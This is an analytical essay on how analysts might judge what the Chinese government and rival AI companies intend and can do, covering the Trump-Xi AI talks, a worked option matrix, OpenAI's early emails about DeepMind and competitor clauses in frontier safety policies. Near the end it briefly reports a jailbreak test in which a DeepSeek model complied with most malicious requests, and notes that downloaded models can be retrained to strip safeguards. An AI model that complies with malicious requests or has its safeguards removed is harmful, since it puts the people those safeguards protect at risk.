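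Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue", according to the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement did not use it. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". A Chinese analyst who took the term literally might think that Washington wanted talks about machines far beyond human ability, much as an American can read too much into 通用人工智能.

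The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19 also differ. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for cooperation on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. Each government may have stressed what suited its audience. Bessent's account is good evidence of what Washington thinks the two sides agreed, but weaker evidence of what Xi thinks he promised.

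The dialogue has modest aims so far. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), while Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

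### A worked matrix

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. Suppose an American analyst had used this recommendation as the stimulus for a Red Hat analysis and asked how Beijing would respond.

The analyst would first have to decide what Chinese leaders thought had happened. The commission can only recommend, and Congress often ignores such advice, but Beijing may not have known this. An official used to a system in which major announcements bring further instructions might have taken the recommendation as an early sign of a decision. An analyst could easily miss this possibility by assuming that Beijing understood the commission's role, just as the analysts of 1962 assumed that Khrushchev understood American politics.

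The matrix below is this reference's own illustration, written in late 2026. It uses the columns of the Defense Intelligence Agency's worksheet.

| Chinese option | Objective | Benefits | Risks | Implications (Chinese / US) | Indications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State crash programme | Reach AGI before the US, or soon after | Brings scattered chips together; denies the US a monopoly | Too few advanced chips; a costly failure; tighter US controls | Other technologies wait / the US faces a real race | The state concentrates chips and researchers; leaders make AGI a national target |
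| Continued emphasis on deployment | Raise productivity and reduce dependence on foreign technology | Pays off even if AGI is far away; helps with a shrinking workforce | The US reaches AGI first and gains a lasting advantage | Keeps a later race possible / the US has more time but may not believe it | AI targets for industry and services; money spread over many fields |
| Negotiated limits | Restrain the American programme and prevent accidents | Gains time to make better chips; treats China as an equal power | The limits fix China's lag in place; the US cheats | Must accept some inspection / must accept limits on its own companies | Proposals for specific caps; regular talks between technical staff |

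Some of these entries rest on public evidence. ChinaTalk describes the scattered chips and notes that Xi talks in general terms about repeating "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era effort that built China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. On foreign dependence, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke discuss a 2024 party resolution that set out to overcome China's technological chokepoints. Qian suggests that the state supports robotics partly because the workforce is shrinking. The fear of tighter controls follows from Washington's October 2022 chip restrictions, and the Geneva talks had already made negotiation a realistic option. The entries about inspection, cheating and a fixed lag are guesses based on the general logic of arms control.

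The most important premise, and the least supported, is what Chinese leaders believed about AGI. Based on the risks column, the choice depends on when they expected it and whether they thought it would bring a lasting advantage. Deployment was clearly the safest choice if they expected AGI in thirty years, but it might have looked reckless if they expected it in three. ChinaTalk found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected it soon, but that doesn't establish that they didn't.

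Events through 2026 fit the deployment row best. The new Five-Year Plan pairs general-purpose models with models for particular industries, and the state has kept promoting "AI+", its programme for adding AI to other sectors. But AI+ was already in the government's 2024 work report, months before the commission made its recommendation, so the programme can't have been a response to that recommendation.

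There is less sign of a crash programme. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no major investment in one by September 2025, and CNAS still did not find AGI at the centre of Chinese AI work in August 2026. In November Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that the United States would license to them. He attributed this to China's wish to build its own chip industry. A government that expects Washington to cut off supplies could build one while racing, so the low orders don't necessarily mean that China is in no hurry. An American might conclude that they do by assuming that a country in a race would buy every chip it could.

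The American and Chinese governments have resumed talks and agreed on an incident channel, but neither has announced a cap on what its companies may build. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, observed that the United States was shaping much of the proposed agenda, which doesn't suggest that China is campaigning hard to restrain the American programme.

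The plan's instruction to explore AGI doesn't fit any of the three rows well. Johnson's dual track, in which the state supports AGI research and deployment together, would have needed a fourth row. An analyst relying on these three would not have been looking for a dual track.

The matrix fits events reasonably well, but this is not evidence for the technique, because someone who already knows what happened will choose options and signs that resemble it, even when trying not to. The matrix also had no probabilities, so almost nothing could have proved it wrong, and there is no forecast made without it for comparison. It is also unclear whether the recommendation influenced Chinese policy.

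The test proposed earlier for red hat sessions would also work for the matrix, as long as it started before the outcome was known. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026. China specialists could pick one decision that Beijing might make there, such as whether to publish rules for the incident channel, and assign a probability to each option. One meeting would provide very little evidence, but researchers could repeat the test for every round of talks.

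### What Chinese military documents reveal

Analysts can also read what Chinese specialists write for one another. Sam Bresnick read 59 Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (CSET, 2024). Chinese defence experts thought that technical problems, including poor data and the difficulty of testing AI systems, could keep their military from benefiting fully from AI. An American who had only heard Chinese leaders' speeches about military AI would probably have expected these experts to be more confident.

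The articles are limited evidence of what the state intends. Their authors advise and teach but mostly don't make the decisions, and some may stress China's weaknesses because they want money to fix them. The military is also unlikely to let anyone describe its most sensitive projects in a public journal.

In February 2026 CSET published a study of a different source, the Chinese military's procurement requests. These show what units are asking suppliers to build, and a unit that is ready to pay for something probably wants it. But a request doesn't show that the supplier delivered a working system or that soldiers use it, and the public requests leave out secret purchases. The requests and the journal articles are more useful together. If a unit asks for a system that depends on data the journal authors say China lacks, the analyst has evidence that the unit wants the system and a reason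 to doubt that it exists yet.

The journal articles may also help explain the Shenzhen agreement, at least as Bessent described it. Commanders who don't trust an AI system give up little by promising to keep a person in charge of it. If that is why Beijing agreed, it could become less willing to make that promise as the systems improve.

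## Estimating what rival AI companies intend and can do

Red hat analysis is in some ways easier to apply to an AI company than to a government. Many AI companies have a founder or small group in charge, which suits Heuer and Pherson's method. Competitors can also buy and test a company's products, and they often employ its former staff.

Researchers at rival companies read the same papers and use similar methods, so each company can easily fall into mirror imaging and assume that the others share its aims. An engineer may correctly predict how a competitor will train its next model but misjudge why the competitor wants that model or what would make the competitor stop.

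The people in charge may also have less freedom than outsiders think. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, some decisions need wider agreement, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If the company goes ahead with a model partly because it adds little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the risk report. Someone who considers only the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could therefore misjudge what Anthropic will do.

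### What OpenAI's founders believed about DeepMind

OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they worried about DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought the year before. Many of their emails became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI's blog posts, and a forum user collected them in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The emails show what the founders knew about DeepMind and what they only supposed, though nobody in them follows a formal procedure for judging a rival.

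Some information about rivals was available in public records. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, sent Elon Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, while the top universities had between 20 and 30 each. Karpathy also put DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 at about $250 million, not counting computing power, and guessed that they had since doubled.

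In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had previously worked at Google, estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. OpenAI had 600. Sutskever also wrote that DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, allowed each researcher 50 processors and had rented 5,000 more from Google Brain for its Go-playing program, but he didn't say how he knew.

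The founders had much less evidence about DeepMind's motives. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, later told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Brockman also believed that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". They offered no evidence for these claims in the emails.

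Nando de Freitas, a researcher who had reported to Hassabis, called most of what the emails say about DeepMind "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder (2024). He said DeepMind's staff were simply scientists and had opened their laboratories to Musk in particular. De Freitas had reasons to defend his former employer and may not have known everything Hassabis wanted. But if he is right about Musk's access, Musk had a better chance than most outsiders to ask DeepMind's researchers about their aims.

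These beliefs cost OpenAI money. On the day it launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make huge job offers to OpenAI's staff the next day "to try to kill it". Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had responded by raising the salary of each member of its founding team by $100,000. The raises may have been a sensible precaution even if the rumour was false, since OpenAI had few researchers and needed to keep them.

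Musk's reaction to the conference figures is harder to defend. He wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", although Karpathy had warned that some companies cared less about publishing. Brockman replied that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers. Less than five years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, though by then it had raised money on the scale that Musk and Karpathy thought it lacked.

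The founders did not even understand one another's aims. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement because "we don't understand your cost function", meaning what he was trying to achieve. They also feared that Musk would keep absolute control of the company, though he said he didn't want it. If they were this unsure of men they had worked with for almost two years, their confidence about Hassabis, whom they knew mainly as a competitor, deserves little weight.

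### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Companies' estimates of one another now affect how carefully they handle their own models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company guards against severe harm, says it may lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when OpenAI published it.

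OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company was still using the framework in September 2026, when it judged that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The clause may not last, because OpenAI has promised to revise the framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. The last column of the table is this report's own analysis.

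| Clause | What the company must establish | What it does then | How a wrong estimate could weaken safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: marginal risk | A rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, under the conditions above | OpenAI misses safeguards that outsiders can't see |
| Anthropic: in the lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delays its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead | Anthropic overestimates a competitor and does not delay |
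| Anthropic: competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Matches or exceeds their safety, delaying if necessary | Anthropic wrongly doubts one competitor, so the commitment does not apply |
| Anthropic: general improvement | A competitor has a clearly better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Anthropic does not notice the better safeguard |

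OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it works only if OpenAI can judge the rival's safeguards correctly. Suppose two companies follow this rule, and their safeguards deserve scores of 9 and 8 out of 10. The first tests the second's model but can't see how closely the second monitors its users, so it gives the second a 5 and drops to 6 itself. The second makes the same kind of mistake, gives the first a 4 and drops to 5. Each still believes it is the safer of the two. OpenAI's other conditions would make this less likely, especially if the rival saw the announcement of the change and corrected the mistake, but a company may not want to reveal its monitoring to a competitor.

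Anthropic's first commitment, to delay if it has "clear evidence" that it is safely ahead, would rarely apply if it overestimated its rivals. Musk wrote in 2016 that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That is reasonable advice for a company trying to win, but a company that followed it would rarely find such evidence. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether it is safely ahead. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its own judgement.

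Anthropic adopted this approach in February 2026. Its earlier policy was to stop training a sufficiently capable model unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor quoted an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

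In August OpenAI slowed down alone, at least for a while. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and to early signs of Astra's hacking ability, and does not mention competitors.

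A competitor convinced that nobody slows down voluntarily might have dismissed the announcement as cover for technical trouble. Analysts in a red hat session could start from the announcement and ask what OpenAI's leaders had just learned, who was pressuring them and what they would need to see before resuming. Former employees would be useful participants, provided they did not reveal confidential information.

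### Anthropic's scenarios and Ding's objections

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures for AI competition between the United States and China. In the first, the US government tightens controls on chip exports and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones (distillation), and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the second, the government does neither, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts AI faster than the United States and sells it cheaply abroad.

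The scenarios give China different capabilities, but in both the Communist Party seeks AI leadership for repression and military power. Anthropic also treats Chinese statements unevenly. When executives complain that they lack chips, it takes this as confirmation that export controls work, but when officials call the controls futile, it suspects them of trying to influence Washington. That suspicion may be correct, but executives may also stress shortages to win state support. Anthropic would benefit from the controls it recommends, because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

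Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputed seven of the paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He objected first to the deadline. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, but Ding has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away. His objection is a fair warning about such forecasts in general, though Amodei's own date had moved by only a year or two.

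Ding's argument about adoption is stronger. Anthropic wrote that an army could field a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten earlier technologies and found that they took far longer to spread. Electricity changed armies over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would be faster than the United States, because Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. But cloud computing is an older technology, and Chinese hospitals and ports have adopted AI quickly.

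One reader replied that Ding dismissed the possibility that AI could improve enormously in a short time by helping to build its successors. Events since May partly support this objection. By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. That suggests capabilities are advancing quickly, but it is little evidence of how fast armies and businesses will adopt them, which was Ding's main point.

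A red hat analysis could help most with the disagreement over safety talks. Anthropic expects a large American lead to make China more willing to cooperate. Ding expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation, and he is not convinced that a large lead would make AI safer. Specialists could take "Washington closes the remaining gaps in its chip controls" as the stimulus and ask whether Chinese leaders would make concessions or leave the talks. Anthropic's scenarios present Beijing's response as a result of American strength, without describing how the decision would look from Beijing.

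### The different aims of Chinese companies

Predicting what Beijing wants is also not enough to predict what Chinese companies will do. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, most of them talk about AGI less than American companies do, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, are exceptions. MiniMax and Moonshot have focused on getting strong performance from limited computing power. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a smartphone with an assistant that operates apps by itself, while Huawei is asking app developers to build agents that can work with Huawei's. Unitree and other robotics firms are trying to mass-produce humanoid robots.

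An American company that treated all of these companies as rivals in a race to AGI would misread several of them. One company can also have several aims. Alibaba's chief executive discusses AGI, but the company also gives away its Qwen models to attract customers for its other services and is building AI into shopping apps and smart glasses.

A shortage of chips and money would push Chinese companies towards efficient models regardless of what they wanted to build. Their openness may be temporary. Brookings describes free models as a way to win users, and Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. An analyst who assumed these companies were open on principle would not have expected that change.

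It is also unclear how far the state can use what a company builds. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had been first to develop a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, the Communist Party would have had first access. Ding considers this partly valid because Chinese rules require certain companies to report software vulnerabilities to the government. But he cites a study that found the rules unclear about who must report and how serious a flaw must be before it has to be reported. Analysts should therefore estimate separately what DeepSeek can build, what DeepSeek wants to do with it and what the government could make the company do.

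### Measuring capability

Imagining how Liang thinks might help an analyst predict whether DeepSeek will keep giving its models away. To judge how good the models are, outsiders need to look at releases, test results and computing power instead.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. Its scores on mathematics and programming tests were close to those of OpenAI's o1, then the best-known model of this kind. People who judged Chinese companies mainly by their access to chips had expected a much larger gap. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17% on January 27 as investors reconsidered how much computing power good models required.

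Anyone could download R1, so outsiders could check how well it performed, but the release did not settle how DeepSeek had achieved this. Anthropic says Chinese companies have talented staff but have stayed close to American companies through distillation and by getting around chip controls. Brookings considers distillation only part of the explanation, because Chinese companies have published genuine technical innovations that American AI leaders recognise. The answer affects forecasts, because the companies will fall behind once the copying stops if they depend heavily on American models, but can keep up more easily if they depend on their own methods.

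In later tests, DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning and on tasks that a model carries out alone, probably with far less computing power, according to Brookings. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards of R1-0528, an update of R1, using a common technique for getting around a model's restrictions. Anthropic reports that the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

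OpenAI would need evidence of this kind before it could use its competitor clause. However, a test of safeguards does not show that the model is capable enough to be dangerous, nor does good performance show that a company has made its model safe. Users can also change a downloaded model. Perplexity, an American AI company, retrained a version of R1 to remove its censorship, and others could remove safeguards the same way.

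In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that the best American systems were estimated to be "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. It called such estimates uncertain and didn't explain the method behind this one. The lead of 12 to 24 months in its first scenario is a goal for 2028.

One way to measure the gap between American and Chinese AI companies is to compare when their models reached the same score on the same test. If an American model reached that score in January and a Chinese model in August, the Chinese companies were seven months behind on that test. The result depends on the test, and this method can make a distilled model look better than it is if the model learned to answer typical test questions but does worse on unfamiliar work.

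Computing power is more useful for predicting what happens next. Anthropic cites a forecast that the chips Huawei produces will have 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. But domestic production is a poor measure of the computing power Chinese companies can use, so these figures don't show that they will soon fall far behind. Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cites.

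Companies also keep some of their best models private. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, so anyone comparing publicly available models that month would have underestimated the American lead. Chinese companies may be holding back models too. Outsiders can't test withheld models, so they must estimate what a company has from leaks, its computing power and their judgement of what it would want to hide.
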